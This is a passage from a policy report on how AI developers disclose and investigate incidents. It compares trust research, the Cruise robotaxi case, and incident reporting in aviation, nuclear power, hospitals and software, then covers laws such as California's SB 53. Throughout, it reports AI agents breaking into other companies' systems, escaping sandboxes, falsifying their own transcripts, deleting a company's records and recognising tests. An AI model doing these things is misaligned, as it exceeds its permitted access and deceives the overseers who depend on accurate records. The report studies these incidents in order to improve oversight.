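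This is useful to AI developers, because they can explain how they found an incident long before they know why the model misbehaved. For example, Anthropic could truthfully say in July that it had searched its own records. But these experiments compare confession only with exposure, and not with a secret that nobody discovers. They also measure a single reaction to a single story, whereas OpenAI published its account in instalments over five weeks. Regulators and business customers may not react as students do.

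### When an apology helps

An apology admits guilt, which lowers trust, but also promises better conduct, which can restore it. *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) tested which effect is stronger. In the first experiment, 200 students watched a job interview with an accountant whose former employer said she had filed a false tax return. Some students heard that she had not known the tax rules, and others that she had done so deliberately. She then either apologised or denied the accusation.

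In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling that she was guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings out of 7 for her integrity and for the students' willingness to hire her. It leaves out the cases in which the ruling cleared her.

| Accusation | Integrity after apology | Integrity after denial | Hiring after apology | Hiring after denial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance, unproven | 5.32 | 4.27 | 4.56 | 4.22 |
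| Deliberate, unproven | 2.73 | 4.39 | 3.57 | 4.45 |
| Ignorance, proven | 4.60 | 2.62 | 4.21 | 2.85 |
| Deliberate, proven | 2.63 | 2.72 | 4.07 | 2.82 |

Before any ruling, apologising worked better when the accusation was ignorance, and denial worked better when it was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain this by how people judge ability and honesty. Even a skilled accountant can make a mistake, so one failure is weak evidence about her ability. But people assume that an honest accountant would never falsify a return, so a single admission convinces them that she is dishonest.

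A false denial badly damaged the accountant's standing if she was accused of ignorance and later proved guilty. When the offence was deliberate, the students rated her integrity about equally low whether she had confessed or lied, but they were much less willing to hire her if she had lied. The experiment therefore shows that denying serious misconduct is a real temptation, especially when proof seems unlikely.

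AI developers usually present their incidents as failures of competence, such as a badly configured test or a missed alert. If that is true, these results favour an apology. Denial is risky after a break-in because the affected company may have logs that disprove it. However, the students were judging a stranger in a single interview, while a large developer has a long public record and many people who can speak for it. An apology also doesn't correct a faulty explanation. Anthropic came forward voluntarily but still had to withdraw much of its July account.

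### What share prices reveal

Share prices come closer to measuring a company's actual losses than students' ratings do. In an event study, researchers estimate how a share would normally have moved with the market, then attribute the rest of its movement to the news:

$$AR = R - (\alpha + \beta R_m)$$

Here *R* is the share's return that day, *R*<sub>m</sub> is the market's return, and *AR* is the abnormal return. α and β describe the share's usual relationship with the market. Suppose a share usually matches the market exactly, so α is 0 and β is 1. If the market rises by 1% on the day of the news and the share falls by 0.5%, the abnormal return is −1.5%. Researchers add up the abnormal returns over a few days around the announcement.

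Landmann's *The Impact of Data Security on Firm Value* found an average loss of 1.33% over three days across 366 firms that suffered data breaches between 2013 and mid-2018. Insurance Journal (2018) describes another study that found an average loss of about 1%, and more when attackers took personal financial information. Repeated attacks did disproportionate damage, while firms whose boards had a way of overseeing risk did better. *The Dynamics of Stock Market Responses Following the Cyber-Attacks News* (Muktadir-Al-Mukit and Ali, 2025) found worse reactions where society expected more protection of private data. An AI company that markets itself on safety might face a similar reaction if it fails to meet expectations.

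The published averages may still be too high. *Financial Crime and Punishment*, a review of 111 studies of share prices after companies' financial crimes, concluded that the reported losses were exaggerated by a factor of more than three. If the same were true of data breaches, Landmann's 1.33% would fall below 0.5%. Financial crimes are a different kind of news, so this is a reason to treat the published averages with caution, but not to adjust them by the same factor.

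*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) compared cyber-attacks that firms had disclosed with attacks that they had withheld and outsiders later discovered. It found that share values fell by about 0.7% in the month of a disclosure, but by 3.6% when outsiders uncovered an attack. Secrecy alone doesn't explain the difference, because managers tended to withhold the more severe attacks. Investors might have reacted badly to those attacks even if the firms had disclosed them at once.

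Event studies of share prices are of little direct use for assessing the 2026 incidents. OpenAI had no publicly traded shares when it disclosed the July intrusion. Google and Meta did, but a few unauthorised logins matter little to businesses of their size, and an effect well below 1% would be too small to distinguish from ordinary price changes. Share prices also reflect expected profits, so they can recover while the public still distrusts the company.

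### Cruise

An incomplete account of an incident can badly damage a company that depends on official permission, as it did Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi business. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and made the taxi pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly seven miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries, and the human driver fled.

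Cruise met several government agencies the next day. By then, more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) says the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped. Cruise said it had shown the whole video.

Quinn Emanuel's report, which Cruise published in January 2024, partly reconciles these accounts. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff had played or tried to play the full video, but that poor internet connections had probably interfered in some meetings. Staff did not mention the dragging aloud because they were relying on the video to show it. Cruise also left the dragging out of written reports to the federal road safety regulator, and its press statements focused on the driver who had fled. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them"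 attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise had intended to deceive them.

The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and received the full footage on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless cars, and the state's utilities regulator suspended the company's permit to carry passengers in them. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide.

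| Consequence | Event or telling? |
|---|---|
| November 2023: recall of 950 cars to correct the software | The event |
| A settlement with the woman, reportedly $8 million to $12 million | Mainly the event |
| October 2023: loss of the driverless permits | Both: the DMV said the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety |
| November and December 2023: the chief executive and a co-founder resign; Cruise dismisses nine executives and cuts about 900 jobs, a quarter of its staff | Both |
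| 2024: $112,500 to the state's utilities regulator | The telling |
| 2024: $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator | The telling |
| 2024: a $500,000 criminal fine for a false report | The telling |
| December 2024: General Motors stops funding the robotaxi business | Both, along with rising costs and competition |

The penalties for how Cruise reported the collision total about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the more than $10 billion that General Motors had invested in the company. Most of that money was spent before the collision, so it should not all be counted as a loss caused by poor reporting. Losing permission to operate was more serious than the penalties, because Cruise could no longer earn money from its driverless cars in its most important city.

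The timing suggests that the way Cruise reported the collision affected the DMV's decision. The DMV had known about the collision for three weeks and had let Cruise continue. It suspended the permits 11 days after it received the footage of the dragging. But the DMV learned from that footage both that the software had made the injuries worse and that Cruise had not made this clear. It might have suspended the permits for the first reason alone.

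In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona. Police released footage within days, but the state still suspended Uber's tests, and the company sold its self-driving business in 2020. A full and prompt account might therefore not have saved Cruise, although it would probably have avoided the fines and made it easier to regain its permits.

Cruise's experience also fits Kim and colleagues' distinction, because the software fault raised doubts about the company's competence and its silence about the fault raised doubts about its integrity. OpenAI took a similar risk in July when it gave an incomplete account of how it had discovered the intrusion. Readers who later learn what was left out may conclude that the company meant to mislead them, even if it did not.

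The main difference between the two cases is permits. California could suspend Cruise's permits and take its cars off the road, but no American agency had licensed OpenAI to train its models, so there was no licence to revoke. An AI developer's reputation can therefore suffer for much longer before the damage affects what it is allowed to do.

### Customers, staff and officials in 2026

OpenAI's reported revenue rose after the July intrusion. The Business Times put its annualised revenue at more than $40 billion in mid-August, and Axios put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion at the end of September. Both measures project a full year's revenue from a recent period. The size of the increase is uncertain because the two measures may count different things, Axios relied on unnamed sources, and a 75% rise in under seven weeks would be extraordinary.

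Even a correct figure would not show that the intrusion did no harm, because revenue might have risen faster without it. OpenAI began selling a more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, and large customers often sign contracts months ahead. Harm to the company's value would also be hard to detect. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI was seeking investment in late September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, compared with $852 billion in March. If the intrusion had cost OpenAI 1.33% of its March value, the average in Landmann's study, the loss would have been about $11 billion, which is too small to detect within a rise of about $550 billion.

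Opinion polls also need a comparison. Suppose trust in OpenAI fell by eight points between June and August, while trust in a developer with no incident fell by five. At most three of the eight points could reasonably be attributed to OpenAI's own incident. By September that comparison had become difficult, because Anthropic, Meta and Google had all disclosed their own break-ins. People who don't distinguish between the companies may also have blamed the whole industry.

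Staff are in a better position than customers to judge a developer's conduct, but their reasons for leaving vary. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company had vested, and giving up that money makes his concern more credible. But his warning was about AI as a whole, and Anthropic had been more forthcoming than most developers about its incidents. His departure is therefore weak evidence of how much any particular disclosure harmed the company's reputation.

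Official reactions are usually easier to connect with particular incidents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September specifically into OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach. California's lawsuit followed in November and concerns both the intrusion and OpenAI's statements about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, has a broader inquiry into several AI companies. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. If so, the disclosure can't have caused the inquiry, although it may have given investigators more to ask about.

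The effects of an incident are easier to distinguish from the effects of how it was reported in the Medicare and Philadelphia cases. Officials reported no serious harm in either case, but complained publicly about how late they had heard. Prompt notice would not have prevented either incident, but it would have given the officials much less to complain about.

### Pauses as evidence of good faith

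Developers can also try to restore trust with a costly signal, which is an action that would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. A careless company can promise to improve as easily as a careful one. Delaying a product costs money, so it could be more convincing than a promise.

An expensive pause does not always show that a developer is careful. Suppose a two-week pause would cost any developer $200 million, and being believed to be careful is worth $100 million. A careful developer expects the pause to prevent $150 million of future damage, so the net cost is $50 million and it pauses. A careless developer sees no danger to prevent, so it expects to bear the full $200 million and keeps working. An outsider can then tell them apart. But if being believed were worth $300 million, both would pause, and an outsider could not tell which was careful.

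In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After an agent escaped its sandbox on 20 September, OpenAI announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. Reuters reported a week later, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in internal tests. Anthropic stopped its external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks.

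These steps are stronger evidence than an apology, but some are harder for outsiders to check than others. Customers can see that a model is not on sale, but not whether a training run has stopped or which models a company counts among its most capable. OpenAI's September pause was supposed to cover the use of its most capable models with tools, yet agents running GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were doing coding work at the company in early October. The pause may have ended by then, or may not have covered that work, but the public announcement did not make this clear.

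A pause may also be a practical necessity. A company that doesn't know how its agents are getting out has good reason to stop running them, whether or not anyone is watching. This makes the pause weaker evidence that the company will sacrifice money when the danger is less obvious, though no less useful as a safety measure.

OpenAI's most persuasive step was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company gave up sales of a finished or nearly finished product while competitors kept releasing theirs. But OpenAI was seeking investment at the time, was already under investigation, and would have been severely criticised if the model had caused another break-in, so concern for its reputation may have made the decision easier.

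### Does candour get punished?

Some people fear that punishing developers for disclosing incidents will teach them to keep quiet. The argument is reasonable, because a developer that finds an incident has to compare the cost of disclosing it with the risk that someone else will. If disclosure costs *D*, exposure by an outsider costs *T*, and the chance of exposure is *p*, a company that cares only about its reputation discloses when

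$$D < p \times T$$

If disclosing an attack costs a company 0.7% of its value and exposure costs 3.6%, as in Amir and colleagues' figures, disclosure pays when the chance of exposure is above about 19%. But the withheld attacks were probably worse, so disclosing one of them might have cost more than 0.7%. If it had cost 2%, disclosure would pay only when the chance of exposure was above 56%. Amir and colleagues estimate that managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that one has happened, so companies in their data had often suffered some of the damage before they disclosed.

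The same reasoning suggests that AI developers are most likely to stay silent about incidents that outsiders are unlikely to discover. A break-in has a considerable chance of being exposed, while a near miss inside a sandbox has almost no chance unless an employee speaks out. A company that thinks only of its reputation would report the break-in and keep quiet about the near miss, even if the near miss revealed a more dangerous tendency.

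The record of 2026 gives only limited support to the fear that public reaction to incidents will discourage developers from disclosing them. In the two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic, Meta and the AI Security Institute all published incidents of their own, and OpenAI added another. In the autumn, after it had already attracted a Senate inquiry, OpenAI also disclosed near misses that no outsider could have found. These disclosures would be hard to explain if the reaction to the July intrusion had had that effect. But the record would not include incidents that companies concealed, and Google disclosed its three break-ins only after a newspaper asked about them.

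It is also hard to find a case where a company was punished mainly for its candour. The Senate inquiry and the California lawsuit both concern the largest intrusion, and the lawsuit accuses OpenAI of saying too little. The FTC inquiry covers both companies that disclosed early and those that waited. This is a problem, because a company gets little visible reward for volunteering information if investigators treat it much like one that delayed. Regulators and customers could change that by judging the incident separately from how the company reported it, and the law could help by protecting those who report.

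### Do alarming disclosures sell the model?

Critics of AI companies often argue that a frightening disclosure is really an advertisement, because a model that can break into a well-defended company must be powerful, and a customer might want that power for other purposes. OpenAI's Max Schwarzer gave this view some support in 2024, when he called o1's workaround in a hacking test one of the model's "best moments".

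Kim and colleagues cite earlier psychological findings that people give more weight to evidence of ability than to evidence of its absence, because one success shows that someone can do something, while a failure may have many causes. A report of a break-in could therefore convince readers that a model is highly capable while making them doubt the company's control of it. A customer who cares more about capability than control might then be more willing to buy.

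Part of the claim is that alarming disclosures increase sales, and this needs its own evidence. The reported rise in OpenAI's revenue fits the claim, but a better model and a growing market would explain it equally well. A business that wants an agent to handle its accounts also has good reason to avoid one known for using other people's passwords. To test the effect, researchers could give business customers the same incident report with and without the details that make the model look impressive, then ask what they would pay for the model and what access they would give it.

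The idea that companies disclose incidents to advertise only partly fits OpenAI's July statement, and it fits two later reports badly. An account meant as advertising should dwell on the model's skill and pass quickly over the company's mistakes. The July statement did stress how capable the unreleased model was, and it described the test environment as secure. But OpenAI's August report described a series of the company's own mistakes, none of which would help to sell a product. Anthropic's September report is an even poorer advertisement, because it withdrew a flattering explanation and disclosed that an Anthropic model had deleted a real company's records.

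The pauses and the shelved release also suggest that advertising was not the main motive, since a company that wanted to profit from a model's dangerous reputation would have little reason to keep the model off the market. But a disclosure written for good reasons can still contain a boast, and readers may be right to discount it. *Weathering the crisis* (2016), an experiment on stealing thunder, found that the tactic worked when readers were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. A developer that fills an incident report with praise for its model's ingenuity could therefore lose some of the trust it hoped to gain by disclosing the incident.

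## How aviation, nuclear power, medicine and software learn from incidents

A pilot who admits to flying at the wrong altitude may temporarily lose her licence, just as an AI developer that admits to an intrusion may lose customers. Several older industries have looked for ways to make such admissions safer or to establish the facts without them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) gives nuclear power, civil aviation, healthcare and pharmaceuticals as examples. The evidence that these industries' systems reduce harm is weaker than their reputation suggests, although people often recommend them as models for AI.

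### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. The crew told United, but the company had no mechanism for passing the warning to other airlines (NASA, 2021).

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) grew out of that crash and began work on 15 April 1976, according to *CALLBACK*, the system's NASA newsletter. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, pays for the system, and NASA runs it. The FAA expected that its power to punish people would discourage them from reporting to it directly, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* (2025) from AOPA, a pilots' association.

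Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA descriptions of what went wrong. Analysts, most of them experienced aviators, read each report and remove the names of people and companies. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* puts the analysts' combined flying time at more than 175,000 hours. If a report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts whoever can fix it. By September 2017, NASA had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued more than 6,350 alerts.

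In return, the reporter gets limited protection. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was inadvertent, she had no other violation in the previous five years, and she sent the report within ten days of the event or of realising what had happened. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. AOPA's *NASA ASRS Reports* notes that pilots often file a report to get this protection, so the system probably receives more reports about broken rules than about hazards that involve no violation.

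Near misses are useful because accidents are rare. Airlines worldwide had about 1.13 accidents per million flights in 2024. At that rate, an airline with 500,000 flights a year has a 57% chance of a year without an accident. If its accident rate doubled, the chance would still be 32%, so its managers can learn very little from an accident-free year. If there were 100 near misses for every accident, the same doubling would raise the expected number of near misses from about 57 to 113, an increase the managers should notice.

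That only works if pilots report a steady share of near misses, and nobody knows whether they do. The reference page *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* warns that people often mistake the reports for a statistically valid dataset. The reports can show that a hazard exists, but not how common it is.

Flying has become far safer since 1976, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to ASRS. After the same crash, the FAA also required large airliners to carry a device that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, and engines, simulators and air traffic control improved too. Nobody compared regions with and without the reporting system. Better evidence comes from individual alerts, where a report leads to a warning and someone corrects the chart or runway sign.

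### Investigating accidents without deciding who pays

When an accident happens, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates. It is independent of the FAA, so it can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. It can't employ an expert on every engine and cockpit, so it uses a party system, in which it invites involved organisations with useful technical knowledge, such as the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, to help gather the facts. It excludes lawyers and insurers. The parties may submit their own conclusions, but the NTSB's staff write the analysis and its board members vote on the probable cause.

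The NTSB also determines the cause of an accident without deciding who should pay, and federal law bars anyone from using its report as evidence in a claim for damages. Courts can still hear the underlying facts, so this does not give the company immunity.

The arrangement creates a conflict of interest, because a manufacturer facing lawsuits has a motive to steer the facts its engineers help to collect. RAND, a research organisation, raised this problem in a review of the NTSB around 2000. But the NTSB can penalise a party that breaks its rules. In June 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about a panel that had blown out of an airliner, after Boeing discussed the investigation with reporters.

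The outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion also depended on OpenAI's records and staff, but OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove material from the report. Under the party system, a company supplies expertise but doesn't control the scope or what the report includes.

The NTSB has already applied this method, which looks for more than broken parts, to a system that learns from data. After an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018, the NTSB found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. The NTSB named the safety driver's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing factor.

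As with ASRS, nobody can measure how many lives the investigations have saved. The NTSB's recommendations are not binding, so the number the FAA adopts gives some measure of the NTSB's influence, but it doesn't show how much the recommendations improved safety. Some would have been adopted anyway as technology improved.

### A severity scale and visiting colleagues in nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979 had a precursor much like TWA 514's. Eighteen months earlier, a valve similar to the one that stuck open at Three Mile Island had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The Davis-Besse operators misread the situation at first but recovered, and nobody made sure that the operators at Three Mile Island learned from it.

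American plant owners founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations later in 1979, and operators around the world formed a similar association in 1989, after Chernobyl. Both run peer reviews, in which experienced staff from other plants spend a couple of weeks watching people work, interviewing them and comparing what they see with agreed standards. These reviewers are difficult to fool because they do the same jobs at their own plants. They report their findings confidentially to the managers of the plant they visited.

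The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale is meant for telling the public how serious an event was. National authorities rate events from 1 to 7, and each level is supposed to be about ten times as severe as the one below. They consider harm to people and the environment, damage to barriers inside the plant, and how many layers of protection failed. Because of the last criterion, a near miss can reach level 3.

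In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining. The lining held, but the event was still rated 3 on the seven-level International Nuclear Event Scale, which takes into account how far safeguards were weakened as well as actual harm. A similar criterion for AI could give a high rating to an incident in which an agent got past four safeguards before the fifth stopped it. But early ratings can be badly wrong. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident at 4 in March 2011 and raised it to 7 a month later.

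Unplanned automatic shutdowns at American reactors fell from several per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Peer review may well have contributed, but the government regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners earned more by keeping their reactors running. The corroded lid shows that a plant can overlook a serious hazard for years despite regular peer reviews.

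### Root-cause analysis and weak remedies in hospitals

Since 1997, the main body that accredits American hospitals has expected them to do a root-cause analysis after a death or serious injury caused by care. A small team reconstructs the sequence of events and interviews the staff involved. It asks why each step seemed reasonable at the time, looks for the conditions that led to it, and recommends changes. If a nurse gave the wrong drug, for example, the team might find that two drugs were stored side by side in nearly identical bottles.

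The team could then tell nurses to read labels more carefully, or it could get the hospital to buy one of the drugs in a different bottle. The US Department of Veterans Affairs grades remedies higher the less they rely on people's memory and attention. The last column below applies the same idea to remedies an AI developer might choose.

| Strength | In a hospital | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
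| Strong | A connector that fits only the right tube | A sandbox with no physical route to the internet |
| Intermediate | A checklist before surgery | A rule that staff pause a run after a severe alert |
| Weak | Retraining staff, or a new written policy | A reminder to staff to take alerts seriously |

Hospitals tend to choose remedies from the lower rows. Hibbert and colleagues (2018) graded 1,137 recommendations from 227 analyses in the Australian state of Victoria and rated 8% strong, 44% intermediate and 48% weak. Kellogg and colleagues (2017) reviewed 302 analyses from one American hospital system over eight years. Training was the most common remedy, and the same kinds of event kept happening. Hospitals probably favor training because a manager can order it quickly, whereas redesigning a pump requires money and the manufacturer's agreement.

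These grades describe the type of remedy, not its measured effect, so a remedy graded weak may sometimes work. Some evidence is more favourable. Percarpio and Watts (2013) compared 139 veterans' medical centres and found more complications after surgery at those that carried out few analyses. But well-run hospitals probably both investigate their mistakes and operate carefully, so the analyses may not be what protected the patients.

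The grading does not apply perfectly to AI. Retraining hospital staff is a weak remedy because people forget and new colleagues arrive. Retraining a model changes every copy of it, so it could be a strong remedy if the developer can show that the new training worked outside the test that prompted it.

### Software post-mortems and a board that lost its members

Software companies borrowed parts of both approaches for the blameless post-mortem. Google, which helped to popularise the practice, decides in advance which events require one, such as lost data or a failure that monitoring missed. Staff record the timeline, effects, causes and necessary repairs, each assigned to someone, and colleagues review the draft. "Blameless" means the writers assume everyone acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask what made the mistake easy to make.

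In January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a site that hosts software projects, deleted the main database while trying to repair a copy. The company lost about six hours of data. In its post-mortem, GitLab also explained that the regular backups had been failing and that nobody knew because the mail system had rejected the failure notices. Disciplining the engineer would not have fixed the backups.

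The same approach would be useful for the alert of 27 June, when OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue although agents were attacking the internal network. Reviewers would ask what made that look acceptable. But the approach should not protect a decision by senior managers to accept a known danger for the sake of speed, because that decision is itself the cause.

There is little good evidence that blameless post-mortems prevent failures. Industry surveys associate an open culture with more reliable software, but they rely mostly on what staff report about their own companies. Good engineering could also explain both the culture and the reliability. Companies also choose which post-mortems to publish.

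The US government launched the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 to add independent scrutiny, modelling it partly on the NTSB. Its members, government officials and security experts from private companies, served part-time and could not compel anyone to give evidence. Its best-known report, published in April 2024, concerned Chinese hackers who had used a stolen Microsoft key to read American officials' email. The board blamed a series of avoidable errors by Microsoft.

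The board also got Microsoft to correct its public account of how the hackers obtained the key. Microsoft had published a probable explanation in September 2023, and later told the board that it had no evidence for part of the explanation. It published a correction only in March 2024, after repeated questions. Anthropic withdrew its July explanation of its own incidents without such pressure, but other developers may need to be pressed.

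Microsoft announced in May 2024 that it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to security. The report probably contributed to that decision, but Microsoft had already begun a security programme, and Russian hackers had embarrassed it again that January. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members in the middle of an inquiry into Chinese intrusions at American telephone companies. An executive order had created the board, so the department could dismiss them without asking Congress. An AI investigator created the same way could be stopped just as easily.

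### What the UN panel said about aviation and medicine

On 21 September 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly, made the comparison with other industries in a brief on the Hugging Face intrusion. According to the panel's page, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief reviews practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for decision-makers and makes no recommendations. Bouke overstates the brief by writing that the panel "called for" incident reporting like that of aviation and medicine. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 describes its mandate as relevant to policy but not prescriptive.

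In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, panel member Qinghua Lu credits incident reporting, outside scrutiny and overlapping safeguards with helping aviation, medicine and cybersecurity to manage their risks. She adds that these practices "may not be enough" as agents become more capable and harder to monitor.

The panel's best argument for shared reporting is that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. The tests Irregular ran for four AI developers are a good example. Google has not made clear whether anyone noticed the break-ins by its model in May. If someone did, an alert could have prompted the other developers to check whether their tests were connected to the internet. A very similar failure to pass on a warning preceded the crash of TWA 514.

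### How AI developers differ

NASA can hide a reporter's identity because thousands of pilots might have written the same report. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so removing the company's name from an account of agents taking over a package store would do little to hide its source. The solution may be to warn developers about the hazard without describing the incident, for example by asking them to check whether their package stores can reach the internet.

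Reporters would also need different protection. Pilots value the ASRS waiver because the FAA can suspend their licences. AI researchers have no such licence and are more likely to fear being fired or sued by their employers, which NASA's model does not protect against.

Competition is a larger obstacle to peer review. In 1979, most American electricity companies had local monopolies, so they risked little by showing visitors from other plants how they worked. An Anthropic engineer who spent two weeks watching OpenAI train a model would learn things worth a lot of money. Independent specialists could do the visits instead, though few people outside the companies have run training on that scale. Competitors can still share information about hazards, as airlines do. Anthropic, for example, published its finding that tasks rewarding a model for accepting failure seemed to reduce biased reasoning.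 Other developers can use that finding without knowing how Anthropic built the tasks.

The NTSB often takes a year or two to finish a major investigation, but its findings can still be useful because an aircraft type may fly for decades afterwards. An AI developer can replace a model within months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than eight weeks after the intrusion ended. An AI investigator would therefore need to publish interim findings, as the NTSB does, and concentrate on training methods and working practices, which are likely to outlast any one model. Its forms would also need room for new kinds of incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* points out that new abilities can emerge after a model's release and cause incidents of a kind nobody anticipated.

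Crash investigators sometimes have missing or damaged records. Investigators of AI incidents also have to consider whether the system under investigation falsified its records, which is rarely a concern with aircraft. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts in July. Developers can reduce this problem by recording actions on a separate system that the agent cannot write to, much as a flight recorder is separate from the pilots' account. Separate recording does not help with the chain of thought, because the model itself produces it.

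The main difference is that an AI agent can look for a way around a fix, which a mechanical part such as a bolt cannot do. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet about two days after the company rebuilt its package store. In a brief quoted in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* (2026), the panel explains that greater competence usually reduces random mistakes but can make the behaviour worse when a system is pursuing a goal its user doesn't want.

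An AI model is more comparable to a pilot than to a mechanical part, since accident investigators have long studied what pilots wanted and believed. But unlike a pilot's bad habit, a model's may be shared by every copy. This makes it similar to a faulty aircraft design, for which regulators may ground the whole fleet. AI investigators therefore have to ask the same questions about a model that accident investigators ask about a pilot, and then apply the answers to thousands of copies.

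### Rerunning an incident

AI investigators have one great advantage over the NTSB, which can reproduce a flight in a simulator but cannot have the same pilot fly it a hundred times with no memory of the crash. A developer can rerun a model in almost this way by resampling from the recorded run. Suppose 70 of 100 copies attack a company's server when given the original instructions, and 20 of 100 do so when the instructions list the permitted targets. The unclear instructions would then explain much of the behaviour, but the remaining 20 attacks would still need an explanation.

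Anthropic used resampling to check its models' statements that they were in a simulation. None of the other industries described here could have so directly tested an explanation given by the person who caused an incident.

A rerun is less conclusive if the model can tell that it is one. The UN panel's July report warns that leading models are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results, so good behaviour in a rerun is weaker evidence than bad behaviour. Recreating an incident that involved hundreds of agents and a live website is also much harder than restarting one agent. A rerun requires the exact model, its instructions and a copy of the environment it was working in, so a developer should save these immediately, just as crash investigators secure the wreckage before they do anything else.

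## Legal duties to report AI incidents

Airlines and nuclear plants have had to report certain events to their regulators for decades, but similar duties for AI developers are new. The European Union's took effect in August 2025 and California's in January 2026, and New York's will take effect on 1 January 2027. The July intrusion was the first serious test of these laws, and a California official told lawmakers that the intrusion did not meet the threshold for a report.

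### What California counts as an incident

California's law is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. Four kinds of event count:

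1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or changes or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes "death or bodily injury".
4. A model uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

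A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count as property damage.

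SB 53 does not define loss of control, and Carlucci and colleagues criticise both the law and the EU's Code of Practice for lacking a definition precise enough to guide oversight. The gap matters less for reporting than it might seem, because the law's third category of incident requires an injury however loss of control is defined.

A report under SB 53 needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The public cannot obtain the report through a records request, although the state may pass it to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation and apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer must still report, but faces no fine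 under SB 53 if it doesn't.

Two other duties could reveal an incident. Large developers must give the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Frontier developers must not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, unless it was reasonable and made in good faith.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

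New York's RAISE Act resembles California's law more closely than its sponsors first intended. The governor signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment became law in March 2026. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final version dropped outside audits and whistleblower protection and lowered the fines, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. IRMI, an insurance publisher, lists four items that a report must contain, the same four as in California.

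According to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Illinois's SB 315, which also covers audits, uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as the other two states. In effect, the three states share one threshold for reporting.

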